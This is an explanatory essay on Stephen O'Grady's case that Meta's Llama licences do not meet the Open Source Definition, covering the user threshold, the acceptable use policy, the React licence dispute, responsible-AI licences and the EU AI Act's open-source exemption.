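# Stephen O'Grady on whether Meta's Llama licences count as open source

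## O'Grady, Meta and the meaning of open source

Stephen O'Grady, a software industry analyst, holds that Meta is wrong to call its Llama models open source. Meta offers these large language models for download under a licence that limits who may use them and for what, and the accepted definition of open source rules out such limits. O'Grady does not object to the limits themselves. In *Why Open Source Matters* (2023), a post on the site of his firm, RedMonk, he wrote that vendors should be free to license their code however they wish, provided they call it open source only if it meets the definition.

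### Software licences and the term "open source"

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and change. Copyright normally stops other people from copying, altering or redistributing that text without permission. A licence grants that permission, with conditions. Permissive licences, of which Apache, BSD and MIT are the best known, let users do almost anything with the code. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes under the same licence, as O'Grady explained in *Two Open Source Licensing Questions* (2017). Both kinds count as open source. If a company publishes its code but forbids, say, its competitors to use it, the software is usually called "source available".

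The label "open source" came out of a meeting in Palo Alto, California, on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser maker Netscape announced that it would release its source code. According to the Open Source Initiative's history (2006), those present wanted a single name for developing software in the open that would appeal to businesses and stand apart from the more political "free software". Christine Peterson suggested the name they chose. O'Grady writes in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) that the name changed because newcomers thought "free" referred to the price.

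Later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, to explain and protect the label. They first defined it by taking the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, removing the references to Debian, and publishing the result as the Open Source Definition (OSD). *The Open Source Definition* (2006) now has ten criteria for a licence, including that it must not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The text has barely changed, apart from the tenth criterion, which the OSI added in 2004. The OSI reviews licences against the definition, and since October 1999 it has published a list of those it approves. O'Grady treats that list as the test of whether software is open source.

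The OSI does not own the phrase, however. It applied for a trademark and then abandoned the application, as Chad Whitacre recounts in *Something Big Happened in 1998* (2025). Whitacre, who works for the software company Sentry and helped to launch a separate label for restricted licences, also found that "open source" was rare in computing newsgroups before the OSI was founded, although critics of the OSI sometimes say that the phrase was already in wide use before 1998 and that the OSI merely narrowed its meaning. Among about 53 million posts from 1986 to 2013, it appeared in 0.004% of those written before the OSI's founding and 0.686% of those written after. In the memo that led Netscape to publish its code, the phrase occurs once in the version of November 1997 and 305 times in the version reworked for the public in May 1998.

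These counts support O'Grady's argument because they suggest that the phrase "open source" and the definition spread together, but they give nobody a legal means of stopping Meta from using the phrase. When O'Grady calls Meta's usage wrong, he is accusing the company of knowingly departing from a meaning its industry had long agreed on.

### What a model release contains

A definition written for source code is hard to apply to a language model. A developer makes a model by running a program, the training code, on a very large body of text, the training data. This produces the weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its answers. Another program, the deployment code, loads the weights and runs the model. Anyone who has the weights and the deployment code can use the model and adapt it by training it further. To repeat the original training, they would also need the training code, the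 training data and more computing power than most organisations can afford.

Meta published Llama 2's weights and what it called starting code. O'Grady noted in his June 2026 post for RedMonk that Meta has also released scripts for adapting Llama to particular tasks but has withheld the full training code.

Open source licences work through copyright, but O'Grady observed in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) that it is not settled whether copyright applies to weights at all. If it does not, a licence that relies on copyright cannot govern their use.

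One could conclude from this that no model can be open source, and O'Grady later argued in *The Narrows Bridge* (2024) that the term should be kept for source code. His 2023 complaint did not depend on that view, because he objected to restrictions that would also disqualify an ordinary program. The OSI made the same kind of objection in its response to Llama 2, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It accepted for the sake of argument that the term could apply to a language model, but still rejected Meta's licence.

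### O'Grady and RedMonk

O'Grady is principal analyst at RedMonk, which he founded with James Governor in November 2002, according to his profile on the firm's site, *Stephen O'Grady*. Industry analysts study a market and sell research and advice, often to the companies they write about. RedMonk specialises in software developers and the tools they choose. O'Grady's biography on the site for his book *The Software Paradox* lists Dell, IBM, Red Hat and VMware among the vendors he has worked with. His degree is in history, and any authority he has on licences comes from having written about them since at least 2009.

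O'Grady disclosed at the foot of his August 2023 post that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat were RedMonk customers and that Meta was not. The disclosure matters because of the user threshold in the Llama 2 licence, which requires a company with more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) named Snapchat, with 750 million users, as a rival that the clause would seem to shut out. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Alibaba as likely targets, as quoted by Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* (2023), an opinion piece for the technology news site The Register.

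Three of Maffulli's five companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were paying RedMonk. O'Grady's first reaction to Llama 2 was "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook," which Vaughan-Nichols also quoted. In the August post he reversed the comparison and asked readers to imagine a Linux that Facebook could use but those three companies could not.

That is a reason to check his argument against the licence. It is weak evidence that he was arguing on his clients' behalf, since their interests differed. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2, and Amazon's cloud service offered the model from the day of its release, so both stood to gain if Llama did well, whether or not it was called open source. O'Grady also used the August post to criticise Red Hat, a client, for "flirting with the limits of license compliance". The connection deserves more weight in his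 October 2024 post, where he called Meta the worst offender in misusing the term and praised Google for stating openly that its Gemma model does not meet the OSI's definition. Google appears as a client in his disclosures of 2017, 2023 and 2026. Meta appears in none of them, and the most recent, from September 2026, also lists the OSI as a non-customer.

### What Meta said about Llama

Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", free for research and commercial use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Facebook the same day that a more open ecosystem would bring more progress, "which is why we're open-sourcing Llama 2" (Paolo Confino, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, 2023).

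In its announcement, Meta (2023) gave two main reasons for releasing the model. Businesses, start-ups and researchers would get tools they could hardly afford to build themselves. The models would also become safer, because thousands of outsiders could test them, find faults and help fix them, and Meta's teams could learn from their work. The company reported more than 100,000 requests from researchers for the first Llama. It also cited two of its earlier releases that had become standard tools across the industry, PyTorch for building AI systems and React for building web and mobile applications.

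O'Grady later accused Meta of calling Llama open source while leaving out the restrictions. The announcement partly supports his accusation. Meta did not mention the user threshold, but it did mention its acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and presented it as one of several measures for responsible use.

Zuckerberg made the case again in July 2024, in an open letter entitled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta's campaign page, *Open source AI*, carries an extract in which he calls open source necessary for a good future with AI because it would keep power from gathering in a few companies and spread the technology more evenly and safely. The page also describes what others have built with Llama, including a system at the Mayo Clinic meant to improve decisions in radiation therapy. Meta acknowledges there that it benefits too, because if enough developers adopt its models,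 they become a standard and Meta avoids depending on a competitor's closed technology.

Most of these benefits come from letting people download the weights, whether or not Meta calls Llama open source. One of Meta's claims does depend on the name. Meta writes on the campaign page that when AI is open source, "it's available to all", and compares Llama to a community garden where anyone can plant. But a company above the user threshold has to ask Meta for permission to use Llama.

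Meta's wording has since become less uniform. Llama's successor, Muse Spark, began as a closed product in spring 2026. In August Zuckerberg published another essay in favour of open source AI, which ABC News covered in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). That month Meta also announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model under the Apache licence, which is on the OSI's list. In October Meta released a far larger model under a licence with "limited commercial terms", and called the model "open-weight" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The only thing it called open source there was Ice Cubes, an unrelated app it had used to test the model.

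### The React dispute of 2017

O'Grady had written about the company's licences before, when it was still called Facebook. That earlier case concerned React, software that Facebook had built for its own use. Facebook released it under the ordinary BSD licence with a separate document about patents, a combination known as BSD + Patents.

Permission to copy code does not necessarily include permission to use the patents behind it, so some open source licences also grant patent rights, and withdraw them from users who start patent lawsuits. O'Grady compared two such clauses in *Facebook's About Face* (2017). Under the Apache licence, users lose their patent rights to a program only if they sue claiming that the program infringes a patent. Under Facebook's terms, users lost their rights if they asserted any patent against Facebook or its subsidiaries, whatever product the claim concerned. If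 a camera maker had built its website with React and then sued Facebook over a lens patent, it would have immediately lost its patent rights in React under Facebook's terms, but kept them under Apache's. It would still have had BSD permission to use the code, and would have been at risk only if Facebook held a patent that covered React.

In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, barred software under BSD + Patents from those projects. Facebook relicensed its RocksDB database but refused to relicense React. O'Grady wrote on 14 September that he would have advised against the refusal if Facebook had been a client. He thought the company's first mistake was never submitting its licence to the OSI, which the industry accepts as the arbiter. He also asked why Facebook needed a protection that almost none of its peers required.

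A few hours after he posted this, Matt Mullenweg of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, announced that WordPress projects would drop React. Automattic's general counsel saw little risk in the licence, but WordPress ran about a quarter of the world's websites, and Mullenweg did not want to pass the uncertainty on to them. The following week, thirty-five days after its refusal, Facebook said it would move React and three other projects to the MIT licence. It still maintained that BSD + Patents had some benefits for users, but admitted that it had "failed to decisively convince this community" and said it did not want to hold back web software for nontechnical reasons.

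O'Grady thought Facebook dropped the clause because keeping it had become too damaging. He was less sure why the company had included it. Some lawyers argued that it made very little difference to React's users, but he replied that Facebook would hardly have needed so much pressure to give up something worthless. Because React was used almost everywhere, he reasoned, the clause could make hundreds or even thousands of organisations hesitate to sue Facebook over anything. He also allowed for a kinder explanation, which was that patent lawsuits might have become less practical for everyone if other companies had adopted similar terms. He was not wholly satisfied with the outcome, because the MIT licence contains no explicit patent grant. Still, he gave Facebook credit for changing the licence in response to outside criticism, and reminded its critics that the company had chosen to share good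 software.

He was harsher by August 2023, when he wrote of Meta's "repeated poor behavior" with its open source licences and linked the word "repeated" to his React post. In both episodes, the company wrote its own terms and released software under them without the OSI's approval. But anyone could use React for any purpose, including Facebook's competitors, and O'Grady described it in 2017 as open source software. React is therefore a precedent for Meta's use of its own licences, but a poor one for the charge that it misuses the term "open source".

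Meta did not yield this time. The OSI asked it to correct its description of Llama 2. A year later, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI complained that Meta had released new versions under new terms and was still promoting them as open source.

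## How to test the Llama licences against the Open Source Definition

Anyone can check the complaint by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), because Meta's licences and the OSI's definition are both public. A licence must meet all ten criteria in the definition to count as open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (OSI, 2006) gives the reasoning behind the criteria.

### The ten criteria

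1. Free redistribution: anyone may sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection, without owing a royalty.
2. Source code: the program comes with its source, in the form a programmer would choose for making changes.
3. Derived works: users may change the software and distribute the result under the same terms.
4. Integrity of the author's source code: an author may insist that changed versions carry a different name, or that changes travel as separate patches.
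5. No discrimination against persons or groups.
6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour.
7. Distribution of licence: everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights, without needing a further licence.
8. Not specific to a product: the rights do not depend on the software staying in a particular distribution.
9. No restrictions on other software that someone distributes alongside it.
10. Technology-neutral: no term depends on a particular technology or interface, such as a button that users must click to agree.

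The dispute over Llama is mainly about criteria 5 and 6. Under criterion 5, a licence may not exclude anyone. The OSI's reason is that open source benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute on equal terms. The criterion covers even government restrictions, so a licence may remind users that export laws exist but may not make those laws part of its own terms.

A restriction on who may use the software fails the test even if its motive is good. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, people who had the program under that licence were still bound by the restriction and had to include it in their own versions.

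Under criterion 6, a licence may not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field. The OSI gives business and genetic research as examples, and its main aim was to prevent licences that exclude commercial users. In *OSD#5 needs a patch?*, a 2003 message to an OSI mailing list, Rosen gave a broader reason for such rules, writing that supporters of open source do not want software to become a battleground for political, philosophical or business wars.

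### The clauses in each version

Meta has revised the licence with each major release since the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). The lawyer Mitchell marked up the changes between two versions in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Later versions include the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

| Clause | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Criterion it fails |
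|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User threshold: 700 million monthly users, counted in | June 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | March 2025 | 5 |
| Ban on using outputs to improve other language models | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 6 |
| Attribution | Copy of licence, notice file | Also "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Also "Built with Llama" | As 3.1 | As 3.1 | None |
| Start of a new model's name | No rule | "Llama 3" | "Llama" | "Llama" | "Llama" | None |
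| Binding acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| No rights to multimodal models for EU-based licensees | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The user threshold fails criterion 5 because a company above it has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". It also fits badly with criterion 7, since such a company needs a further licence even if it gets its copy from someone else. The only exception is for a company that receives Llama inside a finished product from another licensee.

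Much of the long acceptable use policy attached to Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* repeats the criminal law, such as bans on human trafficking, malware and fraud. But the policy also prohibits uses that are normally legal, including in the military, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that manages the grid for the city of Burlington. The company may not use Llama to run the grid, though a utility may use it for work unrelated to operating infrastructure. Criterion 6 rules out such restrictions, so the policy would fail even if Meta deleted every item that restates the law. By the time of the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), Meta had lengthened the list, adding, for instance, a ban on removing the model's safety measures.

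On a plain reading, the ban on using outputs to improve other language models also fails criterion 6, because it rules out one line of work. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. Developers may now train another model on Llama's output, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

That naming rule is odd but probably compatible with the definition. Criterion 4 lets authors require a different name for changed versions, so that users know who is responsible for what. Meta requires the opposite, and none of the ten criteria addresses that case. Open source licences commonly require users to give credit.

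The European exclusion applies only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, get no right to use, copy or modify these models, although they may use products that others build with them. According to Meta's FAQ, a company headquartered elsewhere may have developers in its EU office work with the models, and may sell the resulting product in the EU. The exclusion would fail criterion 5 even if Meta added it out of caution about European law, for the same reason that a clause enforcing export controls would.

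Under another clause, which recalls the React dispute, licensees who sue, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their own rights, lose their licence on the day they file. The clause is much narrower than Facebook's terms for React and closer to the Apache clause, though it covers copyright claims as well as patent claims. The OSI has not listed it among its objections to Llama.

### Who has to ask Meta

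Suppose an app grows from 10 million monthly users in June 2023 to 800 million in March 2025. Its owner may use Llama 2 without asking Meta, even if it first downloads the model in 2025, because the Llama 2 licence counts only users in June 2023. It must ask Meta before using Llama 4, because the Llama 4 licence counts users in March 2025. A social network that shrank from 750 million monthly users to 500 million over the same period would need permission for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

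The count also includes users of any product from the company or its affiliates, even products without Llama. A small subsidiary of a very large company is therefore over the limit from the start.

Short summaries often omit the date. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes Llama as "Free if you have under 700M users", and Belshaw, in *Llama 3 is only free to use*, calls the model free "until monthly active users exceed 700m". By either account, the app in the example would have lost free use of Llama 2 once it passed 700 million users. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, correctly noted that the month that mattered was June.

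The threshold in the Llama licences depends on a company's size, not on whether it competes with Meta. The more common summary, that Meta's competitors cannot use Llama, is therefore too strong. One of the hosts summarised the restriction as "Our competitors" in *Open source is at a crossroads*, Changelog's 2023 podcast interview with O'Grady. Robison reported that ChatGPT, from Meta's rival OpenAI, had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. On that figure, OpenAI would have been well below the limit, although the separate ban on outputs would have stopped it from using Llama 2 to improve its own models. In the same interview, O'Grady repeated his comparison with a Linux closed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is also too strong. Meta's FAQ lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the partners that host and distribute Llama, so Meta has evidently given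 them permission.

Companies that are among the very largest when a Llama model is released must get Meta's consent to use it. This is milder than a ban on competitors, but it still fails criterion 5, which requires equal rights for everyone, because a company that needs Meta's consent does not have the same rights as others.

### What the OSI and the free software groups found

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reached the same conclusion in 2023. It held that Llama 2 fails criterion 5 because of the user threshold and criterion 6 because of the acceptable use policy. It did not dispute that Meta may want to limit competitors' use of Llama, but it said a licence that does so cannot be open source. It argued against the use policy on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which uses will be good or bad, and that uses in some of the areas on Meta's list, such as controlled substances and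 critical infrastructure, might be highly beneficial. The OSI also objected to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) quoted the head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects. She similarly thought the limit on the number of users made the licence neither free nor open source.

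In 2025 the Open Source Initiative found that the Llama 3 licences still failed both criteria, as well as "freedom 0", the first of the free software movement's four freedoms, which is to use a program for any purpose. The OSI also wrote that the newer licences excluded people in the European Union from using the model. That overstates the clause, which does not apply to text-only models or end users, but the exclusion is still discriminatory.

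The four freedoms come from the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which had published an evaluation of the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025. According to Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), the foundation told people not to use the licence or any software released under it. It said the licence denies users their freedom and claims for Meta powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through laws. The FSF judges whether software is free, not whether it is open source, so its verdict does not settle O'Grady's point. But it objected to the same kind of term and had no stake in defending the OSI's label.

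### Duties about code and limits on who uses it

The Changelog hosts asked O'Grady, in effect, why an open source licence may force people to publish their changes, as the GPL does, but may not stop them from using the software to run a power grid. They pointed out that some companies refuse GPL software, so developers have always had to care about licences.

He answered that copyleft concerns "your responsibilities regarding the source code". Anyone may use a GPL program, and everyone who distributes a changed version has the same obligation to share its source code. Even the stricter AGPL, which also applies when someone runs a changed program as a network service, only requires sharing the changes. The newer restrictions depend on facts about the user, such as the size of the business or the field it works in. A developer can see what has happened to the code but may not know the company's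 revenue or how many users it has.

The Llama licences' attribution and notice file requirements pass the test because they are duties attached to the material. The threshold and the European exclusion fail because they depend on who the licensee is, and the use policy fails because it depends on what the licensee does.

O'Grady applies the same reasoning to ethical restrictions. He told the Changelog that he could support most of the impulses behind them, but that they did not work in practice and that licensing was "the wrong mechanism". The hosts supplied the example of JSHint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, which had a standard MIT licence plus a sentence saying that the software should be used for good and not evil. Companies avoided it because nobody could say what that meant, and a later maintainer had to track down past contributors and get their signatures before removing the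 sentence. O'Grady said no large company would accept such a term. This objection has limited force against Llama because Meta's list of restrictions is far more specific and Meta explains parts of it.

### The case for restricting use

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued for restricting use through licences, which O'Grady rejects. They observed that companies' ethical guidelines are not enforceable and that legislation is slow, whereas a developer can put binding conditions into a licence immediately. Developers also know the weaknesses of their own models. The paper discusses an image-captioning model that always produces an answer, even for an object absent from its training data, and suggests a clause forbidding its use to identify things for visually impaired people, who might be harmed by relying on it.

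They presented licences as a middle course between unrestricted release and no release. OpenAI had at first published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Developers who share that fear but still want to publish could use a licence to forbid the uses that worry them.

Enforcement is the weak point, and Contractor and colleagues discussed it openly. The owner has to discover a violation and then be ready to sue for breach of contract or infringement. They hoped that most companies would police themselves, because corporate lawyers check licence terms before a product ships. Such checks may well restrain a bank or a hospital, but they seem less likely to stop a fraudster.

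Later evidence gives them some support on adoption and little on enforcement. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023, and called for standard wording so that the variety would not confuse users (*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, 2024). McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues later examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025). Of the roughly 650,000 models with a licence, 12.1% had one that restricted behaviour and 61.5% had an ordinary open source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) used a different sample and put custom licences with use rules at 17.8%. But the 2025 paper called tools for detecting violations "severely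 lacking" and noted that courts had not tested the clauses.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) wondered how far the drafters of a widely used "responsible AI" licence meant to pursue unethical uses and how far they meant to express concern. The FSF went further in April 2026, in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It called these licences unethical because they can keep people from using a program for the common good while giving users no more control over their computing.

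It is unclear whether such clauses do any good, but O'Grady's charge against Meta does not depend on the answer. One can accept the whole case for Meta's use policy and still conclude that Meta should not call Llama open source, because even advocates of use restrictions agree that licences containing them are not open source. Contractor and colleagues noted that the "Good, not Evil" sentence violates the Open Source Definition. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues called it "obvious" that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms, and said they use the terms RAIL and OpenRAIL to distinguish these licences from open source ones.

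### Whether AI needs its own definition first

The remaining defence is that the test is out of date. The OSI wrote its criteria for programs, and when Llama 2 appeared there was no agreed definition of open source for AI models. Meta has used this uncertainty without quite arguing from it. Jonathan Torres, its associate general counsel for AI and open source, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that the company supported the OSI's effort to define open source AI and would keep taking part.

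Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, defended the limits on Meta's openness in an October 2023 interview with The Verge, which Techyes (2023) also carried. She said they balanced the benefits of sharing against the possible costs to Meta's business. She also argued that existing licences did not suit models trained on vast amounts of outside data, because users might face more liability if a model's output infringed copyright.

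Her point about liability is reasonable, but it would justify different clauses from the ones in dispute. Meta already disclaims responsibility for what Llama produces, and doing so breaks none of the ten criteria. Liability for outputs does not explain why a company with 800 million users should need permission when one with 600 million does not. The cost to Meta's business explains that threshold better, and the OSI never denied Meta's right to protect its business.

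In *AI: The Difference Between Open and Open Source*, O'Grady (2024) replied to the general defence that February. He granted that the industry had no definition of open source AI and that writing one would be hard. It was unclear, for instance, whether a developer would have to supply the training data. But he wrote that "it's easy to tell what it is not", and he was confident that no future definition would admit licences with limits based on user counts or revenue. In the meantime, a company could respect the term, as Google had by calling its Gemma models open but not open source.

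The logic is sound as far as it goes, because one can know that a condition is necessary without having the complete list. O'Grady did assume that the rule against discrimination would carry over from programs to models, which someone could dispute. McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025 that a French government centre for digital regulation prefers highly open models whose licences forbid unethical use, but that preference is not a proposal to call them open source. The OSI's definition for AI, published in October 2024, kept the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. This supports O'Grady's prediction only mildly, since the OSI also wrote the earlier definition.

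*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) still found no single agreed definition, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reported no settled consensus on how open source principles apply to weights. The unsettled questions there are mostly which components a developer must release and whether ordinary licences can govern weights.

Meta's licence, however, covers program code as well as weights. It defines Llama to include the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, and it applies the same user threshold and use policy to that code. The industry has had a definition of open source for program code since 1998.

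## How to judge whether the wrong label does harm

O'Grady argued in *Why Open Source Matters*, his August 2023 post for RedMonk, that misusing the term "open source" does harm. That needs its own argument, because a company can misuse the term without leaving anyone worse off. He opened the post by quoting Matt Asay's line in the trade publication InfoWorld that whether something is open source "doesn't really matter".

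### Developers who ignore licences

Asay's reason was that developers do not care about licences and have not for years. O'Grady agreed that they don't, writing that many developers had chosen a licence for their own work by copying the one on a project they admired. But he told the Changelog podcast that Asay's argument was "nonsense", because developers can ignore licences only thanks to the open source definition. It forbids limits on use, so developers who use an open source program never have to check how many users their company has or how much it earns.

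Employers care about licences even when their developers do not. Early in his career, O'Grady was building a system that let doctors view medical records from home, but web browsers could not display the scans. After a long search he found a plug-in that could. His managers then asked about its licence, which would have put the customer in legal trouble from the first day, so the team had to find another plug-in.

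O'Grady wrote that saying the definition does not matter because developers do not care is like saying climate change does not matter because citizens do not care. The analogy shows that something can be harmful even if people are indifferent to it, but it is not evidence that the wrong label does harm. Climate scientists have measurements, while O'Grady offered none for the damage to the term. In the interview, he pointed out another difference, which is that one person can do little about the climate, but any developer can object when a company calls a restricted licence open source. Companies do sometimes correct themselves. The podcast's hosts recalled that Sentry had announced its Codecov tool as open source, although the licence was restricted, and had then changed the announcement.

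*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a later study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum devoted to openly released models, gives Asay some support. The forum's members knew that many "open" releases fall short of the definitions, and they argued about missing training data, missing code and licence terms. They still put practical usefulness first, partly because hardly any of them could afford to retrain a large model even with all the materials. But people who discuss licences on a specialist forum are among the least likely to be fooled by a wrong label, and O'Grady was worried about people who know less about licences.

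### What happens if every project does it

O'Grady also conceded that one mislabelled project, even an important one, does little damage because the industry is so large. Each vendor can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that its own use of the term hurts none of its developers. He answered with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A vendor should ask what the industry would look like if every project used the term that way.

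O'Grady expected developers to face a mass of differing restrictions, so that they could not combine some programs and some companies could not use certain programs at all. The restrictions would probably grow too, since vendors had already changed their licences without asking anyone, some more than once. He also expected that ordinary users would no longer be able to tell restricted software from open source, which he thought "much, much worse".

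The wrong label directly causes only the confusion. If every vendor adopted its own restrictions and correctly called the result source available, as O'Grady says vendors are free to do, the restrictions would conflict just as badly. The label contributes to the conflicts only if it encourages vendors to add restrictions.

O'Grady thinks the wrong label does harm because a vendor that misuses the term gets the "marketing bump from open source" while keeping the exclusivity of proprietary software. The Changelog hosts had an example of how a licence affects contributors. HashiCorp had moved Terraform, its tool for managing cloud computing, from an open source licence to a restricted one, and a group of users had started an independent version. One of them, Josh Padnick, had told the hosts that the group would never have invested so much work in Terraform if it had carried the restricted licence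 from the start. If many contributors think this way, a vendor that labels a restricted licence honestly loses a good deal of free labour that it might have kept with a false label. Padnick was speaking about one project, however, and about software that outsiders help to write.

Kant's test shows what would follow if every vendor misused the term, but it doesn't predict that they will. A vendor may reasonably reply that most will not. O'Grady's answer was that each company that changes its licence makes it easier for the next to do the same. He also saw vendors and their investors beginning to act together, which worried him because no company could change the definition alone.

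### The comparison with Linux

O'Grady compared Llama with Linux to show where restrictions could lead. In the July version, which Vaughan-Nichols quoted, he asks Meta how it would like to be shut out. In the August version, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are shut out instead. That is closer to Llama's case because Meta is the company that benefits, but it overstates the restriction, since Meta lets all three distribute Llama.

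A fairer comparison would be a Linux that those three could use only if Facebook agreed. That would still be a serious restriction, because large companies would have had less reason to build their businesses on Linux, or to pay people to improve it, if a rival could refuse them the next version. In the same article, Maffulli of the OSI similarly said that open source lets people decide how to use a technology without having to deal with another party.

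The comparison is also weaker because companies that use Linux contribute to a shared program, while those that adapt Llama mostly make their own variants. Less shared work therefore depends on Meta's consent.

Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is closer to what O'Grady describes. Under the *Kimi-K3* licence, a business that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called this limit "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is above it, including Amazon. Few organisations can run such a large model themselves, so the limit also affects many of the cloud companies' customers.

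Even so, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. That could mean that the need for an agreement had limited competition, although first-day prices are weak evidence.

### A product with three licences

Here is a small example of the conflicting restrictions that O'Grady feared. Suppose a company sells software for answering customers' questions and lets its clients adapt and query three models. The company uses each model under its original licence. One is an early version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023).

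| Component | Type of limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Users | Permission from Meta if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in March 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | Revenue | Agreement with Moonshot if a seller of model access has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months |
| Qwen, first licence | Competition | No use of the model or its output to improve other language models |

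At first the company has two million users and $8 million in yearly revenue, and none of the conditions affects it. In its second year, its code is unchanged but its revenue reaches $25 million, so it must now reach an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

Next, its engineers decide to train their own model on the product's past answers. They may use the answers from Qwen only if the new model is based on Qwen. They may use those from Llama, but if they distribute the new model, its name must begin with "Llama". If they did not record which model produced each answer, they cannot separate the two sets of answers.

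Finally, a social network that had 800 million users in March 2025 buys the company. The new owner itself has to ask Meta before using Llama 4.

If the three licences had been open source, neither the company nor its buyer would have lost the right to use the software because of these events. The developers who chose the models could hardly have foreseen the events.

Software can help with part of this. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype program that compares almost 200 licence clauses. They report that it could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Someone would still have to enter the company's revenue and its new owner.

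The same researchers traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped its restrictions by releasing the result under permissive terms, which exposes them and their users to legal claims. Some may have believed the model was open source, and others may never have read the licence. The audit does not distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that people lose track of restrictions but not that the wrong label is the reason.

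### Whether European law rewards the label

O'Grady treated the label as a marketing device. In April 2025 the software developer Willison (2025) suggested another motive in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*. The European Union's AI Act has lighter rules for some models under "free and open-source" licences, and it does not require the OSI to have approved those licences. Willison found it credible that Meta was calling Llama open source partly to qualify for the lighter rules, though he stressed that he was no lawyer and had used a language model to search the Act.

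O'Grady replied that Meta had been misusing the term for much longer, and cited its custom licence for React in 2017. React is a weak example, since O'Grady had called it open source himself. Llama 2 is a better one, because Meta called it open source in July 2023, a year before the final text of the Act. Neither date rules out Willison's theory, because lawmakers were already negotiating the Act in 2023, and a company can keep using an old label for a new reason.

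Three months after Willison's post, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that make the motive much weaker. Among other terms that disqualify a licence from the exemption, they list "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", and give the example of a licence that requires additional licensing above a certain number of monthly active users. On this reading, Llama does not qualify.

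The Commission accepts more restrictions on use than the OSI does. It allows safety terms that restrict use where there is a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. It might therefore allow parts of Meta's acceptable use policy, but the user threshold would still disqualify the licence.

The exemption is also fairly small. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models that pose a "systemic risk" get no exemption, and the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

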